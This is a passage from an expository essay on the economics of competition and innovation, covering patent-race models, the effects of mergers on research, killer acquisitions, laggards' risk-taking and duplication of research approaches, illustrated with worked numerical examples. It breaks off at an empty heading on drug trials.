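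The car industry looks more like Loury's race. In a study by Hashmi and Van Biesebroeck (2016), adding a fifth competitor to a market with four lowered each firm's innovation by 16%, and by as much as 19% in some cases, but increased innovation in the industry as a whole. If all five firms innovate 16% less than each of the four did, the total is still 5% higher. Lefouili and Madio attribute the decline in each firm's innovation to rivals taking a larger share of an innovator's gains.

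Evidence from mobile phone networks gives less support to the view that more firms mean more progress, though operators there invest mostly in equipment, not research. Jeanjean and Houngbonon (2017) followed 50 western European operators from 2006 to 2015. In markets with four or five operators, each invested 14 to 23% less than in markets with fewer. Total investment could rise with the number of operators in the short run, but it fell in the long run. Using data covering the OECD countries, Genakos and colleagues (2018) estimated that an average merger from four equal operators to three would raise customers' bills by 16.3% and investment per operator by 19.3%. Together, the three would then invest about a tenth less than the four had, but the study's own estimate for total investment is inconclusive. Orange, a telecoms operator, helped fund Lefouili and Madio's 2024 review, though the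 individual estimates come from other researchers.

Evidence from flat-screen displays contradicts the hard-disk result where that result was strongest. Igami and colleagues (2025) simulated 4,803 possible mergers in the industry between 2001 and 2011, assuming that combining the firms saved no costs. Lefouili and Madio report that about a third of the mergers that left at least two firms raised the incentive to invest, and the rest lowered it. About 95% of the mergers that left one firm raised it. Almost all the mergers left society worse off. The study measures the incentive as the sum of what all the firms would privately gain from investing, and a monopolist keeps gains that rivals would otherwise compete away. So I would not read the 95% as a forecast that monopolists invent more.

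### Why a merger can cut research or raise it

Unlike the exit of a firm, a merger may leave all the research teams in place, with a single owner making the decisions about them. Suppose two laboratories each have a 40% chance of finding a drug. If only one succeeds, it earns $100 million. If both succeed, they compete and earn $30 million each. Raising an independent laboratory's chance of success by one percentage point is worth $720,000, because there is a 60% chance that its rival fails and the drug earns $100 million, and a 40% chance that its rival succeeds and the drug earns $30 million. Now suppose the two merge and a second drug would add nothing to the owner's earnings. The same increase is then worth only $600,000, so the owner spends less on each laboratory.

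Federico, Langus and Valletti (2017) built a model on this logic, in which merging firms always cut their research. Lefouili and Madio note that, in this model, firms outside the merger respond by doing more research, and the industry's total research effort falls only if the industry is concentrated enough. The merger harms consumers in the model whether or not total effort falls.

Denicolò and Polo (2018) noticed that this result assumes the merged firm will keep both laboratories running at equal strength, when it may prefer to close one. Suppose $20 million gives a laboratory a 40% chance of success, so two such laboratories have a 64% chance of at least one success. If spending $40 million in one laboratory gives a 60% chance, the firm should keep both. If it gives a 70% chance, the firm does better with one, and the merger has made the discovery more likely without any increase in spending.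 The disagreement depends on how quickly returns diminish within a single laboratory, which researchers could in principle measure for each industry.

D'Annunzio and colleagues (2025) show that when two firms merge into a monopoly with no savings or shared knowledge, innovation rises if a second success is worth more to the merged firm than to an independent firm competing with the first. If the merged firm in the example could set the prices of both drugs together and earn $140 million from the pair, the second drug would add $40 million instead of $30 million. An extra percentage point of success probability would then be worth $760,000, and research would increase. In Sah and Stiglitz's invariance result, the two values are equal because a price war makes the second success worth nothing to either firm.

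Mergers affect cost-cutting research differently. In a model by Motta and Tarantino (2021), also described by Lefouili and Madio, a merged firm raises its prices and sells less, so it gains less from lowering its costs and invests less in doing so. Its rivals gain customers and invest more. Total investment usually falls in common versions of the model, but Baranes and Vuong (2021) show that it can rise if a rival outside the merger starts with a large enough cost advantage. Mergers may also change which research approaches firms try, as well as how much they spend.

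In 2003 and 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission examined a merger between Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies working on enzyme replacement for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The Commission let the merger stand. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, cited the lack of any established general causal relationship between competition and innovation. Shapiro accepts that statement but thinks it was the wrong basis for the decision. The first company to succeed would have created a market, and the other could still have taken it over with a sufficiently better treatment. When a merger joins the only two firms pursuing a line of research, he argues, an authority should presume that it harms innovation unless the companies can show that they will combine useful assets or keep more of the value they create. This presumption is much narrower than the claim that more firms always mean more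 innovation, and the hard-disk study supports it better than the flat-screen study does.

### What followed real mergers

Large drug companies have merged often enough for researchers to compare those that merged with those that did not. Ornaghi (2009) studied mergers among the biggest drug makers between 1998 and 2004 and found that firms spent less on research and obtained fewer patents after merging. Haucap and colleagues (2019) studied 65 pharmaceutical mergers that the European Commission examined between 1991 and 2007. Three years after merging, the firms applied for fewer patents than similar firms that had not merged, and for fewer still after four years. The difference was concentrated in markets where firms had innovated a lot before the merger.

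However, a company may seek a merger because its research is already in trouble, in which case the research would have declined anyway. Both studies tried to deal with this by pairing each merging firm with a similar one that stayed independent. Danzon and colleagues (2007) made a comparable adjustment for drug and biotechnology mergers from 1988 to 2001. Merged firms' research grew more slowly before the adjustment, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how likely each firm had been to merge. Lefouili and Madio report all three results and don't try to settle the matter.

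Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) ran a sharper test by following individual projects instead of whole companies. Using data on more than 16,000 drug projects between 1989 and 2010, they compared acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own products or research with acquired projects that did not. Buyers were less likely to continue developing the overlapping projects. Laboratory failures should not depend on what else the buyer sells, so the difference suggests that some companies buy a rival project to stop its development, which the economists call a "killer acquisition".

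Two other patterns fit that reading. The effect was stronger in markets with fewer competitors, where a new rival would have cost the buyer more, and weaker when the buyer's patent was close to expiring, since generic drugs would soon take the buyer's profits anyway. This is a harsher form of Arrow's replacement effect, because the established firm pays to prevent an innovation that it has little reason to make itself. Most of the suspicious deals were also small enough that the companies did not legally have to notify the authorities.

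Malek and colleagues (2025) found a more complicated pattern for diabetes drugs. They separated overlap in products from overlap in technology, and measured technology overlap by comparing the wording of patents. When an early-stage project overlapped with the buyer's in both respects, the buyer was less likely to end it, and more follow-up patents appeared. Buyers with no technology in common with the target ended more projects. Lefouili and Madio mention two explanations. The companies may have complementary knowledge, or the buyer may have dropped its own version and kept the one it bought. If the second explanation is right, the number of independent attempts fell by one even though the acquired project survived.

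The prospect of a sale also encourages people to start companies. Eisfeld (2025) estimated that blocking all acquisitions of software start-ups would cut entry by up to 16% in the average market, while blocking only those by large strategic buyers would raise entry by up to 1.5% in the markets affected. Fons-Rosen and colleagues (2024) combined the various effects in a model of the whole economy and found that a ban on buying start-ups would raise annual growth by only about 0.03 percentage points, because larger effects mostly cancel out.

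A few theoretical models suggest that buyouts affect the size of innovations as well as their number. In Cabral (2018), letting a small firm sell its technology to a dominant one increases incremental innovation but reduces the radical innovation that creates a new dominant firm. In Callander and Matouschek (2022), a start-up hoping to be bought stays closer to existing products, because it can demand more money from a company it directly threatens. Both models suggest that acquisitions may make progress steadier as well as changing its speed, but neither is evidence that this has happened.

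### What the data cannot show

In their latest review, Lefouili and Madio conclude that a merger typically has several opposing effects on investment and that the evidence is mixed, which doesn't surprise them because theory allows either result. They are more definite about consumers. In many commonly used models, a merger between similar firms hurts buyers unless the firms share knowledge or gain from combining their work, even in some cases where research increases. They also note that economists know relatively little about how firms outside a merger respond, which matters because the speed of a research race depends on all the competitors.

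Cause and effect are hard to separate, in part, since an industry may be concentrated because one firm has innovated well. Aghion and colleagues point out that this makes competition look worse for innovation than it is. Only a few industries in their study went through the kind of large policy change that gets around this problem. Hashmi's result changed sign between two versions of the same study, which suggests that findings can depend heavily on which outside influence a researcher chooses.

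Merger data also have problems, which the economist Richard Gilbert described in 2022. Authorities block or modify the mergers that worry them most, so the mergers researchers can observe raise fewer competition concerns than a random sample would. Researchers therefore can't tell from them what would have happened after the blocked ones. Few datasets run long enough to capture the full effect on innovation, because a drug, for example, may take a decade or more to reach patients.

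Almost all of these studies also measure how much innovation there is, not how unevenly it arrives. Aghion and colleagues and Hashmi, for example, counted patents, weighted them by citations, and averaged the results for each industry and year. This measure is much the same for an industry with a hundred patents cited once each as for one with a single patent cited a hundred times, even though the first advanced in small steps and the second in one large step.

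Studies that counted patents and citations separately come closest to measuring step size. After the hard-disk mergers there were fewer patents, with more citations each. Valentini (2012) found the reverse in medical devices and photographic equipment between 1988 and 1996, where merged firms produced more patents that had less impact and were less original. Each study covers one or two industries, and neither gives the distribution of citations across patents, which is needed to tell whether a few large advances made up most of the total.

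## Does the leader of a race pull away, and who takes the bigger risks?

Among the British firms that Aghion and colleagues studied, the gap between the best firm in an industry and the others was wider where competition was fiercer. No such gap can open in the race models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, because past research doesn't affect a firm's chance of winning. If past research does help, one firm can lead, and the others have to decide whether to keep up, gamble or quit. Far more firms may then start a race than remain in it a little later.

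### When a small lead ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a race stays competitive and when it becomes a monopoly. In its first model, a firm's hazard rate rises with its experience, which is the time it has spent on research. Each firm pays a fixed amount per year and chooses only whether to stay in, and a firm that stops can't return. The prize is large enough to pay for one firm's research but not for two. Suppose the prize is worth $10 million. A lone firm that would spend $8 million on average before succeeding expects a profit of $2 million. If two evenly matched firms race and spend $6 million each on average, each expects half the prize, $5 million, and so expects to lose $1 million.

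If one firm starts a day before the other, the second firm never starts. Both would lose money in the early years, when they know little, and earn it back later. Once a firm has enough experience, it can expect at least to break even from then on, even if its rival stays in the race. The firm with the head start reaches that point first and will then never quit. The laggard has slightly less experience at that moment, so it faces a loss if it continues and should quit, even though it would win almost half the time if it stayed in. Both firms can foresee this on the first day, so the laggard has no reason to spend anything. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small amount.

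This result requires that the laggard can never overtake the leader in experience, even though it may get lucky and make the discovery first. Fudenberg and colleagues call such overtaking leapfrogging and describe two ways it can happen. In one, research has two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. The less experienced firm may happen to make the preliminary invention first, and the other firm may then quit. Depending on the costs and the prize, the chance of this may keep the laggard in the race until the end or for a limited time, or it may not be enough to make the laggard start.

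The other way is secrecy. In a third model, luck plays no part. Firms advance towards a fixed finishing line, and each sees how far its rival has got only at the end of a period. A firm can advance one step in a period cheaply or two steps at more than twice the cost. If both cross the line in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and they have equal chances if they are level. Let the prize be $10 million, one step cost $0.8 million and two steps cost $2 million. When the leader is one step from the line, the model works out as follows:

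| Laggard's distance behind | Leader's choice | Laggard's choice | Leader's expected profit | Laggard's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the firms are level) | Two steps | Two steps | $3 million | $3 million |
| One step | Two steps 60% of the time, otherwise one | Quits 76% of the time, otherwise two steps | $8 million | 0 |
| Two steps or more | One step | Quits | $9.2 million | 0 |

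When one firm leads by a single step, both firms have to vary their speed unpredictably. If the leader always took the cheap step, the laggard would take two and draw level. If the leader always took two, the laggard would quit, and the leader would have wasted money on its extra speed. A one-step lead raises expected profit from $3 million to $8 million, so level firms work at full speed. In a longer race that starts level, Fudenberg and colleagues find that the firms research quickly until one drops out, and the other then slows to the cheap pace. A larger prize makes level firms work at full speed for longer, but it doesn't bring a firm that is two steps behind back into the race.

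When firms see each other's progress sooner, a smaller lead is enough to decide the race. Halving the delay halves the largest lag at which a firm will still compete. When the delay disappears, ε-preemption returns, and even a tiny lead makes the laggard drop out. Secrecy may therefore keep more firms in a race, because it gives a laggard a chance to catch up before the leader can respond.

### Does the leader or the laggard work harder?

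*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) studies a race between two players to a finishing line. In this model, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and when the rival does affect the winner, it does so only in the first stage. The threat of competition does little to speed up such a race, because the loser can see early on that it will lose.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds luck to the race, so the laggard has a reason to stay. In its main model, the leader works harder than the laggard, and effort increases as the gap between them narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage race.

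A version of the earlier Lee and Wilde example shows why. The prize, interest rate and research cost are the same, but each firm must now make a preliminary invention before the final one.

| Position | Leader's hazard rate | Laggard's hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has the preliminary invention | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| One firm has it | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Both firms have it | 3.37 | 3.37 |

As before, a firm's best hazard rate is half its gain from succeeding, measured in millions of dollars. The leader's position is worth $6 million, so it would gain $4 million by winning the $10 million prize. The laggard would gain only $2.5 million by drawing level, which would raise the value of its position from $0.75 million to $3.27 million. If it draws level, each firm has $6.7 million to gain from the final invention, and both work much harder.

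If the two firms always worked equally hard, the laggard would win 25% of the time, since it would need to catch up and then win an even race. Because the laggard works less hard than the leader, it wins only 19% of the time. Economists call this tendency for a leader to extend its lead "increasing dominance".

The discovery date is also more predictable, relative to the average wait, than in a race with one stage. With two firms, the average wait is 235 days and the standard deviation is 157 days, so the coefficient of variation is 0.67. A single firm working through the same two stages would have a coefficient of 0.71. Almost all of the improvement from the one-stage value of 1 therefore comes from dividing the research into stages rather than from adding a second firm.

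*An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) argues that firms that fall behind in real races often fight back. When the start-up Transmeta unveiled a low-power chip in 2000, Intel promised to match it in 2001 and announced technology that would put it ahead by 2002 or 2003. The private company Celera Genomics started behind in the race to sequence the human genome. By Doraszelski's account, it completed a draft in 2000 before the publicly funded Human Genome Project, although the project had sped up sharply.

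Doraszelski also objected that the stochastic models with several stages are still memory-less within each stage, as Loury's race is throughout. In his model, a firm's hazard rate is

*h* = λ*u* + γ*z*^ψ

where *u* is its current effort and *z* is its stock of knowledge, which can fade as staff leave. The numbers λ and γ set how much each contributes. If ψ is 1, each addition to the stock raises the hazard by the same amount, and if ψ is 2, each addition raises it by more than the one before.

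Knowledge helps a firm win even when it does little new research, so a firm that already has a lot can do less research. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. In one of his numerical examples, with ψ = 1, the leader starts with one and a half times the knowledge that both firms would hold in the long run, and the laggard starts with none. The laggard works harder at every moment. Its chance of winning is 14% if the race ends almost immediately, but 28% if the race runs its course. The leader is still likely to win, so it can cut its spending without much danger.

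Doraszelski solved the model for 1,458 combinations of assumptions and discarded about 4% because of numerical problems. In every remaining case with ψ at 1, the laggard spent more than the leader and the gap in knowledge closed. With ψ at 2, the laggard outspent the leader at every point in only 13% of cases, though the gap still closed at every point in 68%. Often the laggard outspends the leader only after it has built up enough knowledge of its own. Harris and Vickers's finding that rivalry is fiercest between level firms also depends on ψ. In Doraszelski's model, total spending is highest between unequal firms when ψ is 1, but it is highest between level firms in 74% of cases when ψ is 2.

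The models also differ in what research costs. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, a firm must pay a full year's cost to stay in the race, so a firm with poor prospects quits. In Doraszelski's model, a little research costs almost nothing, so a laggard always has a reason to do some. He points out that a firm in his model could win on its old knowledge alone. If knowledge were useful only when combined with current research, the leader would have more reason to work and the results would move towards increasing dominance.

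The evidence Doraszelski cites, which he describes as sparse, suggests that laggards try to catch up. Khanna (1995) found that makers of high-end computers did so when they fell behind the technological frontier, and Lerner (1997) found that disk drive firms behind the industry leader were more likely to innovate. However, firms that gave up early may be missing from such data, which would overstate how often laggards try to catch up.

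### Why a laggard gambles

So far the firms have chosen only how hard to work, but a firm can also choose a riskier project. Suppose a laggard is two steps behind with one period left. Each firm can choose a safe project that gains one step for certain, or a risky one that has a 10% chance of gaining three steps and otherwise gains none. A coin toss decides a tie.

Suppose the leader is two steps ahead with one round left. A safe project moves a firm forward one step, while a risky project has a 10% chance of moving it three steps and otherwise moves it none. If the leader chooses the safe project, the laggard is certain to lose by doing the same. The risky project gives the laggard a 10% chance of drawing level and therefore a 5% chance of winning, if a tie is equally likely to go either way. The laggard therefore prefers the risky project, even though it gains only 0.3 steps on average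 instead of one. The leader prefers the safe project, because gambling too would raise its chance of losing from 5% to 9%, the probability that its own gamble fails and the laggard's succeeds.

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance*, extended this idea to a race with no final period. He gave conditions under which the leader chooses the low-variance technology and the laggard the high-variance one. He compared this to the intuition in sport that a team that is behind has nothing to lose.

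The reason is how much each firm could gain or lose from a change in the gap. Suppose level firms each have a 50% chance of winning, a firm one step ahead has a 75% chance and a firm two steps ahead has a 90% chance. The firm one step ahead would gain 15 percentage points from another step but lose 25 if the laggard caught up, so it wants the gap to change as little as possible. The laggard would gain 25 points by catching up or lose 15 by falling another step behind, so it wants the gap to change as much as possible. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, used this asymmetry to explain why a laggard may also prefer a different approach from the leader's, even a less promising one.

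Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (2004 working paper; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2007) models how the gap between two firms affects the risks they take. The firms can change the variance of the gap but not its average movement, and they earn more the further ahead they are. Patient firms play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, both firms choose risk when neither is far ahead, so the gap changes quickly and one firm soon becomes dominant.

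Neither firm can leave the race in Cabral and Anderson's model. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) lets firms quit and lets the risky project be slower or faster on average than the safe one. In Liu's model, only the firm that is ahead can make the discovery at any moment. Liu found that the trailing firm always takes the risky project while it stays in the race, however poor the project's average return, and quits when it falls too far behind.

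Suppose the prize is $10 million, research costs each firm $1 million a year, the interest rate is 10% and the leader has a hazard rate of 0.5. The risky project advances as fast as the safe one on average, but the standard deviation of its progress over a year equals one year of safe progress. In Liu's model, the laggard then quits when it is about 1.5 years of safe progress behind. Halving the standard deviation reduces this to 0.75 years. With no variability, the laggard quits as soon as it is behind at all, which is ε-preemption again. If the prize in the original case doubles to $20 million, the laggard continues until it is 2.1 years behind.

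The leader never chooses the risky project if it is no faster on average than the safe one, and always chooses it if it is much faster. If it is only somewhat faster, the leader chooses it when the laggard is close to quitting, because a lucky result would drive the laggard out and an unlucky one would still leave the leader well ahead.

People may also react to falling behind in less calculated ways. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) attributes some of the risky choices by pairs of participants to a fear of falling behind.

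### Many entrants, few contenders

More competitors give firms another reason to take risks. Suppose a safe project is certain to score 10, and a risky one scores 20 or nothing with equal odds, so both average 10. Against one rival that gambles, a firm wins half the time with either project. Against four rivals that gamble, the safe project wins only if all four fail, which happens about 6% of the time. If the firm gambles too, all five firms have the same 20% chance of winning.

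*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about fund managers who compete for the best results over several periods. With several competitors, every manager begins by taking as much risk as possible. In the final period, the leader reduces risk if the lead is large enough, while the others continue to take as much as possible. Data on real funds strongly support this pattern. Research firms probably adjust their risks more slowly, because a fund manager can usually take more risk by buying different shares, whereas a laboratory may need different staff and equipment.

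The gap between firms and the risks they take can therefore grow together. A firm that falls behind has a reason to gamble, and its gambles make the gap more variable. If it catches up, the leader loses the advantage that made safe research attractive. If it falls too far behind, it quits, and in Liu's model the remaining firm then has reason to gamble only if the risky project is worthwhile in its own right. Risk-taking doesn't simply rise with the gap, though, since in Cabral and Anderson's model firms that are level may both take risks too.

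A laggard's failed gamble doesn't lower the frontier, because the leader's result still stands. If the gamble gains more than the laggard's deficit, the frontier jumps. An industry with a cautious leader and a few desperate laggards might therefore advance mostly in small steps from the leader, with an occasional large one from behind. None of these models tests that prediction, but the reasoning suggests that the size of steps in an industry may depend on how far apart the firms are as well as how many there are.

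When laggards quit, a race can have far fewer independent attempts than entrants. Ten firms with a hazard rate of 0.5 per year each would take 2.4 months on average to make a discovery. If eight of them quit at the start because they are behind, the average wait is a year, and an eleventh firm that started even further behind would not shorten it.

Most of the evidence for this comes from models with exactly two firms, so it is uncertain how far a large field would shrink. Cabral warned in 2000 that the number of players matters a great deal, using a comparison with sailing. In a race between two boats, the leader can protect its lead by copying the other's course, but with many boats it can't copy them all, and its best strategy is much more complicated. The size of the prize matters too. In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, the laggard quits only because the prize can't support two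 firms, so a prize large enough for several would keep more of them in the race.

Concentration measures don't directly capture how far behind each firm is or whether it has any way to get ahead, and we need to know both to count the firms really in a race. A firm that is hopelessly behind but still spends heavily on research counts as a large competitor, while a small firm that could leapfrog the leader hardly affects the measure.

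## Do more rivals mean more different approaches?

Firms that stay in a race may still add little to the number of independent attempts. If ten laboratories all test the same material and it doesn't work, all ten fail. Hazard rates add up only when the firms' successes are independent, and firms choose how closely their research resembles a rival's.

### Why rivals pick the same approach

The sociologist Robert Merton collected cases of several scientists independently making the same discovery, which he called "multiples". Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, asked whether competition produces too many of them. In their model, two teams each choose a project and the winner collects the whole prize. Society benefits only from the better result, because making the same discovery twice adds nothing. Each team therefore has a strong interest in winning,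 even though society gains the same amount whichever team makes the discovery.

Suppose a discovery is worth $100 million, both to society and to whoever makes it first. Approach A has a 50% chance of working and approach B has a 30% chance. They cost the same, and their chances of working are independent. Teams using the same approach succeed or fail together, and if two teams succeed, each is equally likely to be first. One team is already using A.

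| Second team's choice | Second team's expected prize | First team's expected prize | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, like its rival | $25 million | $25 million | $50 million |
| B | $22.5 million | $42.5 million | $65 million |

The second team chooses A over B because A earns it $2.5 million more, but this choice costs the first team $17.5 million and society $15 million. A second team on A adds nothing to the chance of a discovery, so the whole $25 million it expects to win comes at the first team's expense. Dasgupta and Maskin describe the same effect in reverse. A team that moves to a different approach benefits its rival, which will more often succeed alone, but the team isn't paid for that benefit.

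The bias arises only if the unusual approach is less promising or more expensive. If B also had a 50% chance, the second team would expect $37.5 million from it and would choose it without encouragement. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society care about correlation for its own sake. In the example, the second team prefers B only if B's chance is above one in three, while society prefers it at any chance above zero. If B's chance is between zero and one in three, the second team wastefully copies the first.

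The teams' choices also depend on what they earn if both succeed. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a price war then leaves both with nothing, so the second team earns money only when the first fails. That is also the only case in which society needs the second team, so the second team chooses B whenever society would want it to. Rivals have the most reason to copy each other when a team can still earn money after both succeed, for example when a patent goes to whichever successful firm files first.

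Dasgupta and Maskin caution that multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one team) don't by themselves show that researchers' projects are too similar, because some parallel work is worth paying for. Multiples also understate duplication, since historians seldom record the teams that tried and failed. Dasgupta and Maskin tentatively conclude that academics work on projects that are "far too similar", but they base this on a model with two teams and offer no count of academic projects to support it.

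### Why a laggard goes another way

Cabral models two laboratories that have fixed budgets and choose between two research paths in each period. Their results are independent if they choose different paths, but on the same path they advance or fail together, as two laboratories testing the same ceramic for a superconductor would.

In the earlier example, level firms each have a 50% chance of winning, a firm one step ahead has 75%, and a firm two steps ahead has 90%. Suppose path A gives a 50% chance of moving forward a step and path B gives 40%, and the leader is one step ahead and takes A. If the laggard also takes A, the two firms succeed or fail together, so the gap can't change and the laggard keeps its 25% chance of winning. If the laggard takes B, it draws level 20% of the time and falls two steps behind 30% of the time. This raises its chance of winning to 25.5%, so it prefers B even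 though B moves it forward less often. If B gave only a 30% chance of a step, the laggard's chance of winning would be 23.5%, and it would take A instead.

The leader wants to take the same path as the laggard, because that protects its lead, while the laggard wants to take a different one. Each firm therefore tries to be unpredictable. When the paths are equally good, both choose at random, so they duplicate each other half the time. When one path is slightly better, the leader takes it more often than the laggard, and the gap grows on average. Cabral proves this for a leader that is far enough ahead and, under further conditions, for any lead. When one path is much better, both firms take it. Being behind can therefore push a firm towards an unusual approach, but only if that approach is nearly as good as the usual one.

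### How much risk equal rivals take

Firms that are level may also choose riskier research than is best for society. Dasgupta and Maskin give an example in which one team's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. Its rival can choose the same kind of project or one whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 and 6. Both kinds of project average 4.5, and the better result wins a prize equal to its score.

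If both teams choose the narrow project, each expects a prize of 2.33 and the better result averages 4.67. If one team switches to the wide project, it wins as often as before but with higher scores, so its expected prize rises to 2.61. The other team's falls to 2.28, and the better result averages 4.89. Society gains from the extra risk because a bad result does no harm when the other team has a better one. But the team that switches gains 0.28 and society only 0.22, because the rest comes out of the other team's expected prize. If the wide project cost 0.25 more, the team would still switch, even though society would lose by it.

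When the wide project costs nothing extra, both teams choose it. The better result then averages 5 instead of 4.67, but its standard deviation triples from 0.24 to 0.71. Competition over risk can therefore improve the best result on average and make it less predictable, with the same number of firms and the same spending.

Dasgupta and Maskin show that competing teams take too much risk provided that very good results are not too rare. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee likewise find that the difference between the risk teams choose and the risk that is best for society depends on skewness, which is whether extreme results are mostly good or mostly bad. De Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, studied a patent race, in which the first team to succeed wins, rather than the team with the best result. They found that if invention times are spread symmetrically around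 their average, the market takes at least as much risk as society would want. This contradicted an earlier paper by Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz.

### What shared uncertainty does to a race

The race models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde assume that each firm's luck is independent of the others'. Vickers (1985), in his doctoral thesis *Patent Races and Market Structure*, added a measure of correlation, σ, that runs from 0, when the firms' uncertainties are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical. In his formula, *n* equally active firms make a discovery as quickly as *n*^(1−σ) independent firms would. Ten firms are as fast as 3.2 independent firms when σ is 0.5, as fast as 1.6 when it is 0.8, and no faster than a single firm when it is 1. Vickers chose the formula partly because it was easy to work with, and σ is not the ordinary statistical correlation, so these numbers only illustrate how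 quickly the benefit of extra firms can shrink.

Correlation also changes how many firms enter and how hard they work. In the earlier version of Loury's race, with a $10 million prize, a $1 million cost of opening a laboratory and no interest, firms enter as long as they can expect a profit.

| Correlation | Firms that enter | Each firm's own hazard per year | Equivalent number of independent firms | Average wait |
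|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.89 | 5 | 82 days |
| 1/3 | 4 | 1.19 | 2.5 | 122 days |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1.49 | 1.7 | 141 days |

Firms work harder when they all face the same uncertainty, because a small advantage then matters more. A firm that puts in 10% more effort than its only rival wins 52.4% of the time if their uncertainties are unrelated, but 54.8% if the correlation is 0.5. The extra effort costs money, so the prize can cover the costs of fewer firms. Vickers found fewer firms, each working harder, under every set of free-entry assumptions he tried.

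When the number of firms is fixed, correlation can raise or lower effort. It makes each firm's chance of winning more sensitive to effort, but it also delays discovery, so firms wait longer for the prize or pay for research longer. In the version of the model where firms pay as they go and don't discount the future, a little correlation raises effort if there are two firms and lowers it if there are three or more.

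An industry may have few firms because its problem offers few distinct approaches. In that case, splitting up those firms would add competitors but few independent attempts.

### More firms bring more variety and more duplication

*The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) directly models how firms choose among many approaches. Exactly one approach will work, and all are equally likely to be the right one, but some cost more to try. Each firm may try as many as it likes. There are no patents, so every firm that tries the right approach gets the innovation, and firms without it can no longer compete. Variety is the share of approaches that at least one firm tries, and duplication occurs when several firms try the same one.

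Suppose there are ten approaches costing $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million, each with a 10% chance of being right. A firm that innovates alone earns $100 million. In an industry of three firms, two successful firms would earn $45 million each and three would earn $25 million each. If nobody succeeds, each keeps earning $15 million with the old technology.

The first firm to try an approach has a 10% chance of earning $100 million instead of $15 million, so the attempt is worth up to $8.5 million. A second firm would have a 10% chance of $45 million, worth $4.5 million, and a third a 10% chance of $25 million, worth $2.5 million. At least one firm therefore tries each of the eight cheapest approaches, at least two try each of the four cheapest, and all three try each of the two cheapest.

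Now suppose two of the firms merge, so that each remaining firm earns $25 million with the old technology. Alternatively, suppose the three firms stay separate but compete more fiercely. Each then earns $5 million with the old technology. If two firms succeed, they earn $25 million each, and if all three succeed, they earn $15 million each.

| Industry | Approaches tried | Total projects | Chance of a discovery | Research spending |
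|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms | 8 | 14 | 80% | $49 million |
| Two firms after a merger | 7 | 11 | 70% | $38 million |
| Three firms competing more fiercely | 9 | 12 | 90% | $49 million |

The merger reduces variety through Arrow's replacement effect, since each firm now earns more from the old technology. It reduces duplication because only two firms are left to try the cheapest approaches. Fiercer competition lowers the profit from the old technology, so firms try approaches that were not worth the money before. It also lowers the profit each firm makes when several succeed, so fewer firms duplicate each other's approaches. In this example the two effects on total spending cancel out, and the chance of a discovery rises by ten percentage points. Letina notes that fiercer competition can therefore raise or lower total spending.

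You can't tell from research budgets alone how many approaches an industry is trying. When the US Department of Justice blocked the merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman in 1998, its main worry about innovation was that two suppliers of military aircraft and electronics would explore fewer approaches than three. The Department of Defense funded most of the research, with or without the merger.

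Duplicated research has some benefit in Letina's model, because buyers pay less when several firms have the innovation. He finds that firms making identical products usually try too few approaches to cutting costs, and he suggests subsidies for projects that are expensive to develop but could pay off well. His result on mergers may not hold if the merged firm becomes more efficient. In *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios*, Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar show that a merger can move investment from the most profitable project to an alternative one, which helps consumers when firms had been investing too much in the first. A merger may therefore make research less concentrated on the same project, even if the industry has fewer researchers.

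### Can one organisation be as varied as several?

A large organisation could, in principle, run every project that several smaller firms would run. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* (Farrell, Gilbert and Katz, 2002) examines when it would choose to. It would do so in Sah and Stiglitz's price war, because the number of projects there doesn't depend on the number of firms. Farrell and colleagues show that this result doesn't hold in other kinds of market.

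In the main example, firms choose how much to produce, and each research project costs 5 and has an independent 10% chance of cutting a firm's unit cost from 10 to 6. The model gives about 10 projects with one firm, 18 with two, a peak of 23 with four, and about 12 with ten. Adding firms at first raises the total because each firm benefits from its own success even when others succeed. Past four firms, the total falls because each firm sells less and so gains less from cheaper production. Average production costs rise with every added firm, even when the number of projects increases, because a successful firm supplies only part of the market.

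A firm may also pursue several approaches to keep rivals out. Suppose two different patents would each allow cheaper production. A firm likely to win one has a strong reason to pursue the other, because a rival that won it would compete away much of the profit. Society gains nothing from the second patent, so the firm can diversify too much.

Internal decision-making matters as well. Farrell and colleagues model a firm in which every level of management must approve a project. In one of their simulations, 20% of proposals are good, and each reviewer approves 60% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones. With one level of review, 27% of approved projects are good, and with three levels, 46% are. But three levels also reject 78% of the good proposals. When reviews are free, adding levels at first increases the number of projects that firms run. When each review costs 0.8 and each project costs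 5, firms with more than two levels do no research.

The simulation assumes an unlimited supply of proposals, so a firm that rejects a good idea can find another. If good ideas are scarce, rejecting one matters more, and another firm with different managers might have funded it. In one model, firms in a less crowded industry choose more levels of review. A large firm may therefore judge its projects better but run fewer of them, which you couldn't tell by counting its laboratories.

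### What drug trials show

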